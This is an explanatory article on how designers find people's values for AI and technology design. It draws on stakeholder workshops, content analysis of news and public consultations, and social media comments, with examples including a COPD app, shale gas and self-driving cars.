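# How public debate, social media and stakeholder meetings are used to find values for AI design

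## What does it mean to find the values people attach to an AI system?

Value elicitation means finding out what people consider important about a technology so that its designers can take it into account. Researchers developed many of its methods on web browsers, medical implants and city planning software, and have since turned to AI systems, including self-driving cars, military drones, health applications and language models. The evidence may come from public documents such as news reports and consultation replies, from social media, or from meetings with the people a system affects.

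Designers need such evidence for Aerial, a health application for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease whose symptoms can suddenly flare up. A patient fills in a 12-item questionnaire and measures blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A statistical model estimates the probability of a flare-up, and a second component turns that probability into advice, ranging from breathing techniques to extra puffs of an inhaler to contacting a healthcare professional immediately. Somebody has to set the probability threshold at which the advice changes. If the threshold is low, many patients will go to the doctor just to be safe, which puts more pressure on healthcare, but if it is too high, some will get help too late.

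Medical data can show how often each error will happen, but not how many unneeded visits are acceptable to avoid one missed flare-up. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues used the app as a test case at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Their participants soon ran into questions that the designers could not have answered for them, such as whether a smoker with worse symptoms should see the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after their health, and whether the app should be given information about smoking at all.

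### Values and their neighbours

Ziegfeld and colleagues define a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds a focus on ethics and morality. The definition affects which values a study reports. The broad one let the TNO researchers count "pressure on healthcare" among the ten values they found for the app, alongside privacy and fairness, although most people would call it a problem.

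A COPD patient who thinks it important to have a say in her own treatment holds autonomy as a value. If she would rather use her inhaler at home tonight than phone the doctor, she has a preference, which is a ranking of one option above another in a particular choice. This preference may come from her wish for autonomy, but it may equally come from a dislike of waiting rooms or a fear of being a nuisance, and nobody can tell which from the choice alone.

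She also distrusts the app, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz explains that values hold across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually refer to specific ones. She could come to like the app and still care as much about autonomy. *Values* (2015), an overview from psychology, adds that researchers study the values of whole societies and groups as well as of individuals, but seldom study attitudes beyond the individual.

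A norm is a rule about what to do or not to do. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, uses autonomy as an example. One norm that follows from autonomy is not to steer users' decisions in a particular direction. A design requirement states what obeying the norm means for the product, in this case that the system must always show users their different options, with the pros and cons of each. A tester can check this in the app. Designers call this sequence from value to norm to requirement a value hierarchy. Working through it takes judgement, since no requirement follows from a value by logic alone.

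### Value sensitive design

Most of this work draws on value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers are supposed to go back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they think through who has a stake in the COPD app and what autonomy means for someone who depends on medication. In the empirical investigation, they study the people themselves through interviews, surveys, observation or any other social science method. In the technical investigation, they examine the product, for instance how moving the app's threshold would help one value and harm another.

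Direct stakeholders use a system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. Patients who use the COPD app are direct stakeholders. If the app sends so many of them to the surgery that someone else cannot get an appointment, that person is an indirect stakeholder. Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. Friedman and colleagues recall an application for bus passengers in which the drivers turned out to be important. They also recall a project that showed live views of a public place on screens in windowless offices. The office workers may have benefited, but the people walking through the place lost some privacy, which was a particular concern for women.

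The categories describe roles, so one person can fall under both. For example, an urban planner who uses a traffic simulation also lives with the roads it helps to plan. Almost any technology has distant effects, so the list of indirect stakeholders can go on indefinitely. Friedman and colleagues advise writing down as many groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, especially where a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat.

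*About VSD*, the Value Sensitive Design research group's own statement, distinguishes designers' personal values from the values a technology explicitly supports and from those of its stakeholders. The distinction mattered in a simulation of land use and transport that Friedman and colleagues describe. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project was committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, so the team scheduled regular design reviews to keep the designers' leaning from displacing that commitment.

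### Asking, observing, or starting from a list

A design team could avoid much of this trouble by starting from a ready-made list. Schwartz's list, the most widely used, has ten basic values, including power, achievement, hedonism, tradition and universalism. The theory also describes which of these values conflict. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between advancing themselves and looking beyond their own interests.

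Many design researchers nevertheless prefer to ask or observe people. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, object that general lists are too generic for practical use and that experts draw them up without involving the people concerned. Priorities also shift with context. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety, for example, may reverse the order in a pandemic. The COPD workshop gives this objection some support. Of the ten values it produced, only tradition appears under the same name on Schwartz's list. Autonomy and fairness are close to values on that list, but it is hard to see which of Schwartz's values would have led a designer to think of transparency.

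One advantage of a fixed list is that its results can be compared across groups. The European Social Survey (2023) documents a values scale based on Schwartz's theory, developed for its core questionnaire and tried out in six national samples. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, while the average order of values is much the same in most societies. Separate workshops, each with its own vocabulary, could not have shown this pattern.

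A list also helps designers notice values that nobody mentions, which matters because people find values hard to name. The TNO participants mostly told personal stories, which the facilitator put into value terms and checked with them where possible. The participants said that a printed list of common healthcare values sometimes helped. Friedman and colleagues see the same benefit, and add that a list can persuade sceptical colleagues that values belong in the design process. But they worry that the list will be incomplete, and that designers will treat the values on it as more important than others.

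In a second TNO workshop, researchers gave three participants from healthcare cards naming concrete factors behind each value, such as pain or stress. The participants thought the cards were more comprehensive than what they would have come up with themselves. But they also used a blank card to add shortness of breath, which the researchers had left out, and ranked it among the three most important factors. A list with blank cards therefore seems better than either a closed list or no list.

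Asking people about their values is also difficult, because they hold many ideas they cannot directly reflect on. Friedman and colleagues therefore advise interviewers to approach a value through a concrete situation and keep asking why. In their example, an elderly person considers a video system that lets relatives see whether she has visitors. She does not mind her family knowing that she has company, but she does not want them to know who it is. Asked why again, she explains that she may have a new friend and that this is none of their business. She might well not have mentioned this if she had been asked directly about privacy.

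Liscio and colleagues are more sceptical of questionnaires, which they think often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match behaviour. They propose instead to infer values from both what people do and the reasons they give for it, because actions alone are ambiguous, as the patient with her inhaler shows.

### Identifying, ranking and combining

Finding people's values can mean several things, and Liscio and colleagues separate three tasks. Identification establishes which values matter in a given context. Estimation, also known as value prioritisation, establishes how each person ranks those values, or how much weight they give each one when they cannot have them all. Aggregation combines many people's rankings into one that can represent the group.

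Each task depends on the one before. If identification misses a value, a later ranking exercise will not recover it. Separating the tasks also makes mistakes easier to trace. When a person does not recognise her own values in the result, the list may lack something she cares about, or the researchers may have misread her behaviour or combined her ranking with everyone else's in the wrong way.

The result of aggregating people's answers depends heavily on the rule used. Suppose five people score the importance of autonomy in the COPD app from 0 to 10. Four give it 2 and the fifth gives it 10. A utilitarian rule, in the sense used here, picks the score with the smallest total distance from everybody's answer. That score is 2, which matches four people's answers exactly but is 8 points from the fifth person's. An egalitarian rule makes the largest distance from anyone's answer as small as possible.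 It picks 6, which is 4 points from everybody's answer.

The egalitarian rule protects the minority, but it is easier to manipulate. If the fifth person really thought 6 and exaggerated to 10, the egalitarian result would rise from 4 to 6, while the utilitarian one would stay at 2. Also, no one in the group gave a score of 6. When people fall into distinct camps, Liscio and colleagues recommend computing several consensus rankings instead of one. Choosing between the rules is a moral decision that more data on people's scores will not settle.

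### Three sources and three ways to go wrong

A 2023 proposal to apply value sensitive design to autonomous weapons combined all three sources of evidence. Researchers would carefully select stakeholders and hold meetings with them. They would also run a content analysis of public sources and social media, labelling texts by written rules so that they can count the values expressed. They would begin technical design with the developers only after these steps.

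Autonomous weapons are a good example of why it helps to use more than one source. There is plenty of public debate to read, but it is polarised. Opponents speak loudly, supporters less so, and most people hardly at all. Meetings could reach some of the people who say little, but military secrecy limits what the organisers can tell them about the actual system. The proposal was a plan for future work and reported no results of its own.

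Reliability, validity and coverage bias describe how well any of these sources performs. A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, for instance if two people who label the same newspaper article find the same values in it. It is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A questionnaire can reliably produce the same ranking every month and still not be valid, because people may abandon their hypothetical answers when they face a real choice. Coverage bias is error caused by some of the affected people being missing from the source or meeting. The workshop that produced the ten values for the COPD app had three participants, all from the researchers' own institute. That was enough to pilot the method, as intended, but not to establish what patients value.

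### Values in alignment research

Much of the work on making language models behave as people want is called value alignment. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how papers in this field treat values. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by number of citations, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. Two of the team then read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences in their place.

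The second figure is more reliable, because pairs of readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, but only 75.1% of the time on whether it defined value at all. For the question about definitions, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here. The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen questions in its table average nearer 70%. The broad pattern is therefore credible, but the exact share of papers without a definition is less certain.

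Preferences stand in for values because of how models are trained. Typically a model writes two replies to the same prompt, a human or another model picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like it. The choice is easy to record, but the reason for it usually isn't recorded. A rater may pick a reply because it is honest, kind or short, and the data will look the same in each case. Smart and colleagues trace this use of preferences to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose.

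Researchers sometimes leave values undefined deliberately. Burns and others, in a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, see "no need to solve human values" before aligning a model well enough to avoid catastrophe. That is reasonable if the aim is only to prevent outcomes that almost everyone would reject. But it doesn't help the designer of the COPD app, who must choose a threshold even though reasonable people disagree about it.

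The review also found that 91% of the papers named no particular group whose values the model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues were an exception, writing in 2022 that their method aligned the language model GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

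## How are values read out of news, policy documents and public consultations?

When a technology becomes controversial, people argue about it in newspapers, parliaments, company reports and letters to the government, and reveal much of what they care about. In 2014 a group of Dutch researchers argued that designers should look for public values, meaning values that serve the public good, in this debate. Designers could also take values from the academic literature, laws or the mission statements of government agencies. But a new technology often has effects that nobody had foreseen when those texts were written, and people start to discuss these effects in the public debate.

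The group's main example was shale gas, a natural gas that companies extract by fracturing deep rock with water and chemicals (fracking). The Dutch debate about it also illustrates a weakness of the argument, which is that debate can start late. A British company applied to explore for shale gas in the south of the Netherlands in September 2008, and for two years it met few difficulties. Local opinion turned only when the authorities awarded the first permits. In 2011, fracking may have caused an earthquake near Blackpool in England, and Dutch television showed *Gasland*, a film in which flames come out of a tap. Anyone who had searched the debate for values in 2009, when the plans were still easy to change, would probably have found very little.

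The researchers saw this problem and concluded that designers have to keep following the debate while they develop and introduce the technology. That helps only if there is a debate, and few people will write to a newspaper about the threshold at which a COPD app tells patients to see a doctor.

They also left open whose opinions should count. For example, some opponents of shale gas worried about the "homeopathic quality" of water. The researchers doubted that this concern deserved serious consideration, but they were reluctant to dismiss minority views in general, because the minority may be the people who live next to the drilling site.

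### Choosing the texts

Content analysis begins with a corpus, the texts that the researchers will read. In a 2016 study, several of the same researchers tested their idea on the Dutch shale gas debate. They started with key documents from May 2010 to November 2013 by the national government, campaign groups, industry and an energy advisory council, then followed references to further documents until the arguments began to repeat. This is a good way to collect the full range of arguments, though it will miss people whom nobody cites.

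A keyword search can cover far more material. *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026), written for the European Commission and the European Parliament, searched 581 popular news sites in the 27 EU countries. The search for terms such as "self-driving cars" in headlines and opening lines found 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025.

The results of such a search depend heavily on the choice of words. Denmark had the least coverage of any country, with 0.24 articles on the subject per 100,000, compared with 29.62 in Italy. But the Danish search terms included *selvstyrende biler* and not *selvkørende biler*, the usual Danish term for self-driving cars. Denmark's low figure may therefore be due more to the search terms than to a lack of coverage in Danish newspapers. The list also includes "unmanned vehicles" in every language, a term that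 can cover military drones as well as cars.

### Units and codebooks

The researchers then decide whether to label whole articles, paragraphs, sentences or arguments. A long article will touch on many values, so labelling it as a whole reveals little about any of them. Labelling single sentences is more precise, but coders may not understand a sentence without the ones around it.

Coders can also disagree about where a relevant passage begins and ends. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had four people mark the evidence cited in a few public comments on AI policy. Their chance-corrected agreement on the location of the passages was 0.71, and they agreed perfectly (1.00) on what kind of passage each one was. Values are much harder to label than citations, so coders in a study of values will usually disagree about both where the passages are and how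 to label them.

The codebook sets out the rules for labelling. Researchers can write it in advance, as Damjanovski and colleagues in effect did by using Schwartz's ten basic values. A fixed list makes results easy to compare, but researchers will put any value missing from it under the nearest heading or lose it altogether. Alternatively, they can build the codebook from the texts by giving each passage a provisional label and then grouping similar labels. The shale gas researchers combined the two approaches, deriving values from the arguments and then refining them using the literature on ethics and technology.

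A useful codebook entry covers what to exclude as well as what to include. For example, coders might apply the accountability label when a passage states or implies that a particular person or organisation should answer for harm, but not when it is only about how likely the harm is, which belongs under safety. Two people then code some texts separately, compare their labels, rewrite the rules that caused trouble, and test the new version on texts they have not yet discussed.

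### From a complaint to a value

Suppose someone writes that "nobody will be to blame" after a self-driving car crashes. Taken literally, this is a prediction and mentions no value. The coder has to supply the unstated norm, that somebody ought to answer for the crash, and then identify the value it serves, which is most obviously accountability. The coder is working up the value hierarchy, from norm to value, whereas a designer would work down it towards a requirement.

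Opponents of shale gas made a similar complaint. They pointed out that the risks of drilling can last for many years, and that the firms responsible may no longer exist by then. The researchers labelled this argument with the values of accountability, health and safety, and welfare.

The obvious answer can still be wrong. The writer may mainly want victims to receive compensation, which is closer to fairness, or may think that companies become careless when nobody can blame them, which is a concern about safety. A commuter who would gladly hand over responsibility to the car could write the same words with approval.

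The surrounding text often helps identify the values behind an argument. One argument against shale gas was that it uses large quantities of drinking water. By itself, this is about making resources last, and the researchers labelled it that way. They added distributive justice because people had also raised the argument when discussing regional water supply and how to share the burdens of industry. Other cases remain debatable. For instance, the researchers put the claim that compensating landowners amounts to bribery under distributive justice alone, but it could just as well express a concern about integrity.

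### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose two coders read the same 200 passages and decide for each one whether it expresses safety.

| | Coder B: safety | Coder B: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: safety** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Coder A: not safety** | 15 | 130 | 145 |
| **Total** | 55 | 145 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 170 passages, or 85%. But most passages are not about safety, so two people who assigned labels at random, at the same rates, would also agree often. Each coder labels 27.5% of passages "safety" and 72.5% "not safety". By chance, both would choose "safety" in 0.275 × 0.275, or about 7.6%, of cases, and "not safety" in 0.725 × 0.725, or about 52.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 60.1%.

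Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (0.850 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

Researchers use different thresholds for acceptable agreement between coders. One popular rule of thumb calls scores from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Stricter content analysts want at least 0.80 and accept scores down to about 0.67 only for tentative conclusions. By that stricter standard, these two coders would have to revisit their codebook.

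Each coder found safety in 55 passages, so it is reasonable to report that roughly a quarter of the passages express it. Saying that the author of a particular passage cares about safety would be much riskier, because the coders agreed on only 40 of the 70 passages that at least one of them labelled. A difference of a few percentage points between supporters and opponents of a technology would also mean little.

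It also matters how the disagreements are split between the coders. If coder A had labelled all 30 disputed passages "safety" and coder B none of them, raw agreement would still be 85%, but coder A would report safety in 35% of the passages and coder B in 20%.

A high kappa would show only that the procedure is reliable. Two coders who have learned the same rule will both put "nobody will be to blame" under accountability, and both may misunderstand the person who wrote it. Researchers can test validity by asking people from the debate. The shale gas researchers gave their definitions to people from industry, campaign groups, research and government, and asked them to match values to 47 arguments. On average, participants chose at least one value similar to the researchers' for 38 of the arguments, or 81%. This is encouraging, but many arguments had two or three labels, which makes a single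 match fairly easy, and the figure is not corrected for chance.

### The same values on both sides

The shale gas researchers collected 97 arguments, 41 for exploration and 56 against. They found six values that concerned the gas and its effects: environmental friendliness, health and safety, welfare, resource durability, international stability and aesthetics. Another three, accountability, procedural justice and distributive justice, concerned how decisions were made and who bore the burdens. A team that considered only the drilling equipment could easily have missed these three.

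Supporters and opponents of shale gas appealed to the same nine values. Both cared about the environment, for example, but supporters said that shale gas offered a cheap and fairly quick way to reduce carbon emissions, while opponents replied that a fossil fuel can never be sustainable. The researchers concluded that the conflict was mostly about what each value requires, and much less about which values matter. Dignum, Pesch and Correlje returned to the debate in *Frames of reference and the interpretation of values* and saw a difficulty for designers, because responsible innovation presumes that everyone understands the values behind a technology in the same way, and here they did not. A list of values alone would have hidden the dispute, so the norms that say what each side thinks those values require need to be recorded too.

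The two sides differed in emphasis, however. In the study's list of arguments, health and safety appears in 27 of the 56 arguments against shale gas and in 12 of the 41 in favour. International stability, which includes depending less on imported energy, appears in eight arguments in favour and one against. The method is good at identifying values, but it was not designed to prioritise them. The list includes each argument once, however many people made it, so these counts don't measure priorities.

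### When the labels move

Researchers can analyse academic writing in the same way. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) looked for the values scholars had discussed in connection with social robots in healthcare, education and the home. They found 2,079 records in four databases and narrowed them down to 43 papers. They sorted 235 extracts from these papers into 24 topics, such as companionship and manipulation, and then into nine values. They showed the result to experts in ethics and philosophy in two focus groups, and revised it to 26 topics under eight values.

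After the revision, 23 of the original 24 topics had the same or nearly the same name, but only four of the nine values kept theirs: autonomy, connectedness, privacy and welfare. The question of who is responsible for a robot's actions, for example, moved from truth to equity. The value names were less stable than the concerns they covered, which is a good reason to give designers the concerns too. A designer who receives only the word "equity" may not think to ask who is responsible for the robot's mistakes.

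Two reviewers divided the papers between them. They tested their selection criteria together on ten papers and discussed doubtful cases, but they did not both code every paper, so there is no kappa (a measure of agreement between coders). Researchers working in North America or Western Europe wrote all 43 papers, and 24 of the papers were about healthcare. The result is best read as a summary of Western researchers' concerns, and patients or pupils might have different ones.

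### What the news puts on the agenda

News coverage has a wider audience, but editors have to choose what to cover. In *Shaping Shared Values*, Miao and Pesch (2026) use agenda-setting theory from media studies to explain how these choices affect values. Coverage makes some issues more prominent than others, as when the media reported much less on climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also presents an issue from a particular angle. Most people react differently to a product described as "95% safe" than to one described as having a "5% failure rate", although a coder would put both under safety. Coverage also links issues, so that readers come to think of battery safety, for example, as part of sustainability.

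Coverage of self-driving cars followed company announcements closely. On 11 October 2024, when Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, the news sites in the study by Damjanovski and colleagues published 53 articles on self-driving cars, more than ten times the daily average. The four largest groups of similar stories were all about robotaxis and progress in self-driving, and three were mainly about Tesla or Waymo. A count of values in these articles will partly reflect what the companies chose to announce.

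Damjanovski and colleagues used software to detect values in the articles. It found achievement in 82.7% of them, universalism in 82.5%, security in 62.9% and self-direction in 53.3%. In Schwartz's theory, universalism means concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. A separate program identified framing, the perspective from which an article presents its subject. The most common frame was capacity and resources, at 20.0%, followed by security and defence at 13.2%. Fairness and equality accounted for only 0.3%, and morality for 0.2%.

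It is hard to believe that more than four fifths of these articles expressed concern for all of humanity while almost none took up fairness or morality. An article can mention a value without making it the main perspective, which explains some of the gap, but the value labels also seem to have been applied very loosely. For instance, the study defines achievement as personal success through demonstrating competence, yet applies the label to companies such as Tesla and Waymo trying to prove their technology. A label that fits four articles in five does little to tell them apart, and the study doesn't report how often human readers would have agreed with it.

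The low figure for fairness suggests that journalists seldom presented self-driving cars as a question of who gains and who loses. It does not show that the public considers fairness unimportant, and a designer who dropped fairness for this reason would be making a serious mistake. Miao and Pesch warn against this inference and advise analysts to ask who benefits from the way an issue is presented, and to speak directly with the people whose views are missing.

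They also think coverage helps to form the values people share. If so, agenda-setting changes people's values as well as distorting the evidence of them, and better sampling could correct only the distortion. A designer who reads about lithium battery fires every week may come to care more about fire and less about the slower harm from mining.

### Who answers a consultation?

Governments often invite comments before they make a rule, and in principle anyone can reply. No editor selects the replies, but they still come only from people who choose to respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared the replies to AI consultations in three countries. Individuals sent 36% of them in Australia, 74% in another country and only 1.4% (one person) in the third. The researchers attributed the differences to how each government had publicised and designed its consultation, and to what the public was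 worried about. For *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a working group published a draft and asked a wide range of experts for feedback. It received just over 60 replies, the vast majority from universities, business and civil society groups.

Researchers can make the imbalance worse when they filter the data. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 US federal consultations on AI. They wanted to study the evidence people cited, so they removed attachments shorter than two pages, which are unlikely to cite much. This removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. Further exclusions left 2,664 comments, and businesses were now the largest group, with 709.

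Excluding short comments was sensible for a study of citations, but it would be a mistake in a study of values, because a translator can explain in one paragraph that she is afraid of losing her work to AI. Anyone who reuses such a corpus to study public values should restore the short comments first.

Organisations also write to influence their readers. According to a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency preferred comments with data and technical recommendations. This gives people a reason to present a moral objection as a technical one, and a coder may then miss the value behind it. Stated values can also differ from practice. Tran and colleagues note that the AI industry calls for evidence-based policy, yet comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the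 same length.

Government documents need the same caution. In a study of 854 federal rules, also cited by Tran and colleagues, about two thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. In the study's interpretation, agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. A long passage about privacy in an official document may therefore have been written as a legal safeguard.

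### Copied and fake comments

Some comments submitted to public consultations are fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. A college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing repeal under invented names.

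Counting the values in those 22 million comments could not have shown what Americans thought was important, because fakes make the number of comments a poor measure of how much people care. They do much less harm when the aim is only to identify values. A fake comment can still contain an argument that real people make, and a reader looking for the range of arguments needs to find each one just once.

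Form letters differ because the thousands of people who sign one may all sincerely hold the view it expresses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares about an issue, but not as independent technical evidence. It also suggests flagging near-identical comments that one organisation has generated with AI. To apply the first proposal, a study of values would code the text of a form letter once and record the number of verified signatures separately.

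Tran and colleagues instead removed exact and near-duplicate comments from their AI consultations, reasoning that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. But comments that do not influence a rule can still be sincere, and deleting the copies also deletes the evidence of how many people were willing to sign. A search for near-duplicates will also miss a campaign that uses a language model to word every comment differently. To detect such a campaign, an agency has to check whether the senders exist and whether they agreed to the comment, which it cannot learn from the text.

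## What can social media show about people's values, and whose values are they?

People who would never reply to a government consultation may still argue about self-driving cars under a news story on Facebook. In 2018 a short article on value sensitive design described social media as a source that researchers in the field had hardly used. People of many backgrounds use it, so researchers can study a particular group's values by reading what its members already write. Koepfler, Shilton and Fleischmann (2013) had made a similar case about homeless people, who are often hard to gather in one room. They pointed out that design methods concerned with values emphasised meeting people face to face, although online conversations reveal values too.

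Social media comments are also attractive because no researcher has prompted them. People interviewed about privacy will talk about privacy, whereas commenters choose their own subjects and words. Zámečník, Havlíčková and colleagues (2021), in *How people speak about autonomous cars*, studied Czech online comments partly because they thought people would worry less about their image there than in a survey. This may be too hopeful, since some commenters said they were experts and the researchers could not tell whether this was true or an attempt to gain authority in the argument.

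*Integrating Social Media into the Design Process* (2022) reports that designers use social media alongside or instead of interviews and focus groups. Researchers who only read comments lose the chance to keep asking why, which Friedman and colleagues advise interviewers to do.

### Collecting the posts

Researchers have to choose a platform, search terms, a period and how much of each conversation to keep. Zámečník and colleagues searched for news articles about autonomous vehicles with at least ten comments, and analysed the discussions under 17 of them, published from 2014 to 2020. Many were on motoring websites, whose readers probably like cars more than most people do. The pleasure of driving was one of the main topics, but it might not have come up in a forum for blind people.

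Keyword searches can return many posts that a study can't use. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention and attitudes of Chinese social media users towards autonomous vehicles*, searched the Chinese platform Weibo for "autonomous vehicle" and "unmanned vehicle" and found 616,355 posts from 2015 to 2023. They removed duplicates, posts from outside China, and posts about aircraft, ships and trains. This left 320,469 posts, or 52%.

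Search terms can also miss relevant material, as those in the Danish news search probably did. On social media, they favour people who know the industry's vocabulary. A search for the two Weibo phrases would miss a post from someone who writes that her husband's bus will soon drive itself.

In a New Zealand study, *Autonomous Mobilities and Social Meanings*, Shammut, Imran and Hasan (2021) searched Facebook pages and found 239 posts with 24,737 comments. After screening for relevance, they kept 57 posts and 4,270 comments, about a sixth of the comments. The paper doesn't give the keywords or the rule for judging relevance, so another team could not repeat the selection.

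It matters when comments were written, because the technology and the news change. The New Zealand researchers pooled comments from 2015 to 2020. They discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a woman, and quote someone who called one death in 210 million kilometres "a fantastic record". But that comment was written in 2016 about an earlier crash, so it doesn't show how people reacted to the one in Arizona.

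The meaning of a comment also depends on the conversation around it. One New Zealander wrote, "I just hope it happens after I retire." The researchers took this as a driver's fear of losing work. Without the thread, it could as easily come from an office worker who enjoys the drive home. A search that collected only comments containing "autonomous vehicle" would have missed it, which is a good reason to search for posts and then read all the replies.

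### What commenters said about self-driving cars

Shammut and colleagues found that New Zealanders associated self-driving cars with safety, jobs, freedom and control. A person with epilepsy, who had never been able to drive, was glad that the next generation would have more freedom. Another commenter thought self-driving cars would help the state take away free movement and turn society into "one great prison". As in the Dutch debate about shale gas, people appealed to the same value but disagreed about what it required.

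The most useful comments for a designer were often about particular situations. One person liked the idea of autonomous cars but still wanted a steering wheel, because they sometimes drove without a destination and did not see how a car would park in a field, which is already close to a design requirement. Others objected on behalf of strangers. One compared protecting drivers' jobs with refusing to use a self-checkout, which suggests a concern for fairness or solidarity that a survey about willingness to buy a car would probably miss.

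The study is good evidence that these concerns exist, but much weaker evidence of how common they are, because it reports no counts of themes or people and no measure of agreement between coders. Its conclusion that the New Zealand public leans towards cars with less automation is therefore stronger than the comments justify.

The Czech researchers found 13 main topics, including legal responsibility, hacking, car sharing and when the technology would be ready. Twelve appeared both in the discussions up to mid-2018 and in the later ones, and only trust in manufacturers was new. This stability is encouraging, but the researchers chose similar websites both times, which may partly explain it.

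One recurring worry was that human drivers would bully cars that always obeyed the rules. Zámečník and colleagues considered this unique to the Czech Republic, but a New Zealander had written in 2016 that drivers would run red lights more often if they knew a driverless car would always stop. A concern in one country's comments may seem to reflect national culture only because it is missing from the other studies the researchers read.

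Privacy did not come up in the Czech discussions, though it is prominent in surveys abroad. The researchers suggest a cultural difference, but also note that commenters rarely strayed from the subject of the article, and the articles didn't mention privacy. An earlier Czech survey they cite gives the cultural explanation some support, because its respondents were not very worried about their data either. However, those respondents were also not very worried about legal questions, which came up very often in the comments. A topic's absence from the comments is therefore no better evidence that people don't care about it than its absence from the news. For example, nobody discussed how the cars would treat pedestrians, though Czechs presumably care about pedestrian safety.

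Zámečník and colleagues attribute much of the negative tone to ignorance and recommend an educational campaign. Better information could help the commenters who confused driver assistance with full autonomy. It would do less for the person who wrote that sacrificing a car's passengers to save others was unacceptable, because that person may understand the technology well and be stating a value.

### When a technology changes the value

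Reading comments early in a technology's life may help with the Collingridge dilemma. Designers can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it does to society, it is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, add that a technology can alter the values people use to judge it. They read online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display, to see how people gave new meanings to privacy.

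Before camera glasses existed, a customer in a café could usually see when a stranger pointed a camera at her. If a stranger can record her just by looking at her, she may come to think privacy includes the right to know whether he is recording. Researchers using a codebook that defined privacy as control over personal records would correctly code her complaint as a privacy concern, but they would miss this new right she was claiming.

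Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making" and claim only a modest ability to anticipate where it will lead. They seem right to be cautious, since people who argue about a product before living with it may change their minds again. Their approach is better for discovering what a value has come to mean than for measuring how many people hold it.

### Who uses each platform

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 US adults, conducted from January to June 2026, shows how much the users of different platforms differ.

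| Share who ever use it | All adults | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Men | Women | High school or less | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84% | 95% | 65% | 85% | 83% | 77% | 90% |
| Facebook | 70% | 69% | 59% | 63% | 77% | 67% | 70% |
| Reddit | 25% | 40% | 6% | 27% | 23% | 12% | 36% |
| X | 18% | 31% | 7% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 22% |

Reddit would be a poor place to find out what Americans with COPD value, because the disease mostly affects older people and only 6% of those aged 65 or over use the site, while 59% use Facebook. Even these figures overstate how many people express their views on the platforms, because they include people who visit occasionally and never write anything. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), only 10% of adults said they used X every day.

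The users of a platform also change over time. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X. By 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did, and in 2026 the shares were about equal. A researcher who compared posts from 2023 and 2025 could easily mistake a change in who was posting for a change in people's opinions about regulating self-driving cars.

The people who write about a given subject are an even narrower group. Li and colleagues identified 86,759 people who had posted about autonomous vehicles on Weibo, and 63% of them were men. The researchers took this as a sign that men are more interested in the subject, but that depends on what share of Weibo's users are men. About half of the people in the study (45,832) had usable ages, and 802 of these, or less than 2%, were between 60 and 75.

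Li and colleagues hoped that so much data would allow "a more representative understanding of public opinion" than small surveys. The data do cover more places and a longer period, but a larger sample reduces only random error. If older people are missing from the platform, collecting another 300,000 posts from it will still leave out their views.

### A few people write most of the posts

Most people who use social media write very little. When Pew Research Center analysed a representative sample of US adults on Twitter in 2021, the most active quarter had written 97% of the tweets. In a typical month, the median user in that group wrote 65 tweets, and the median among everyone else was zero. On TikTok, the most active quarter of US adult users had made 98% of the public videos, according to another Pew study reported in Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most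 of the platform's content* (2024).

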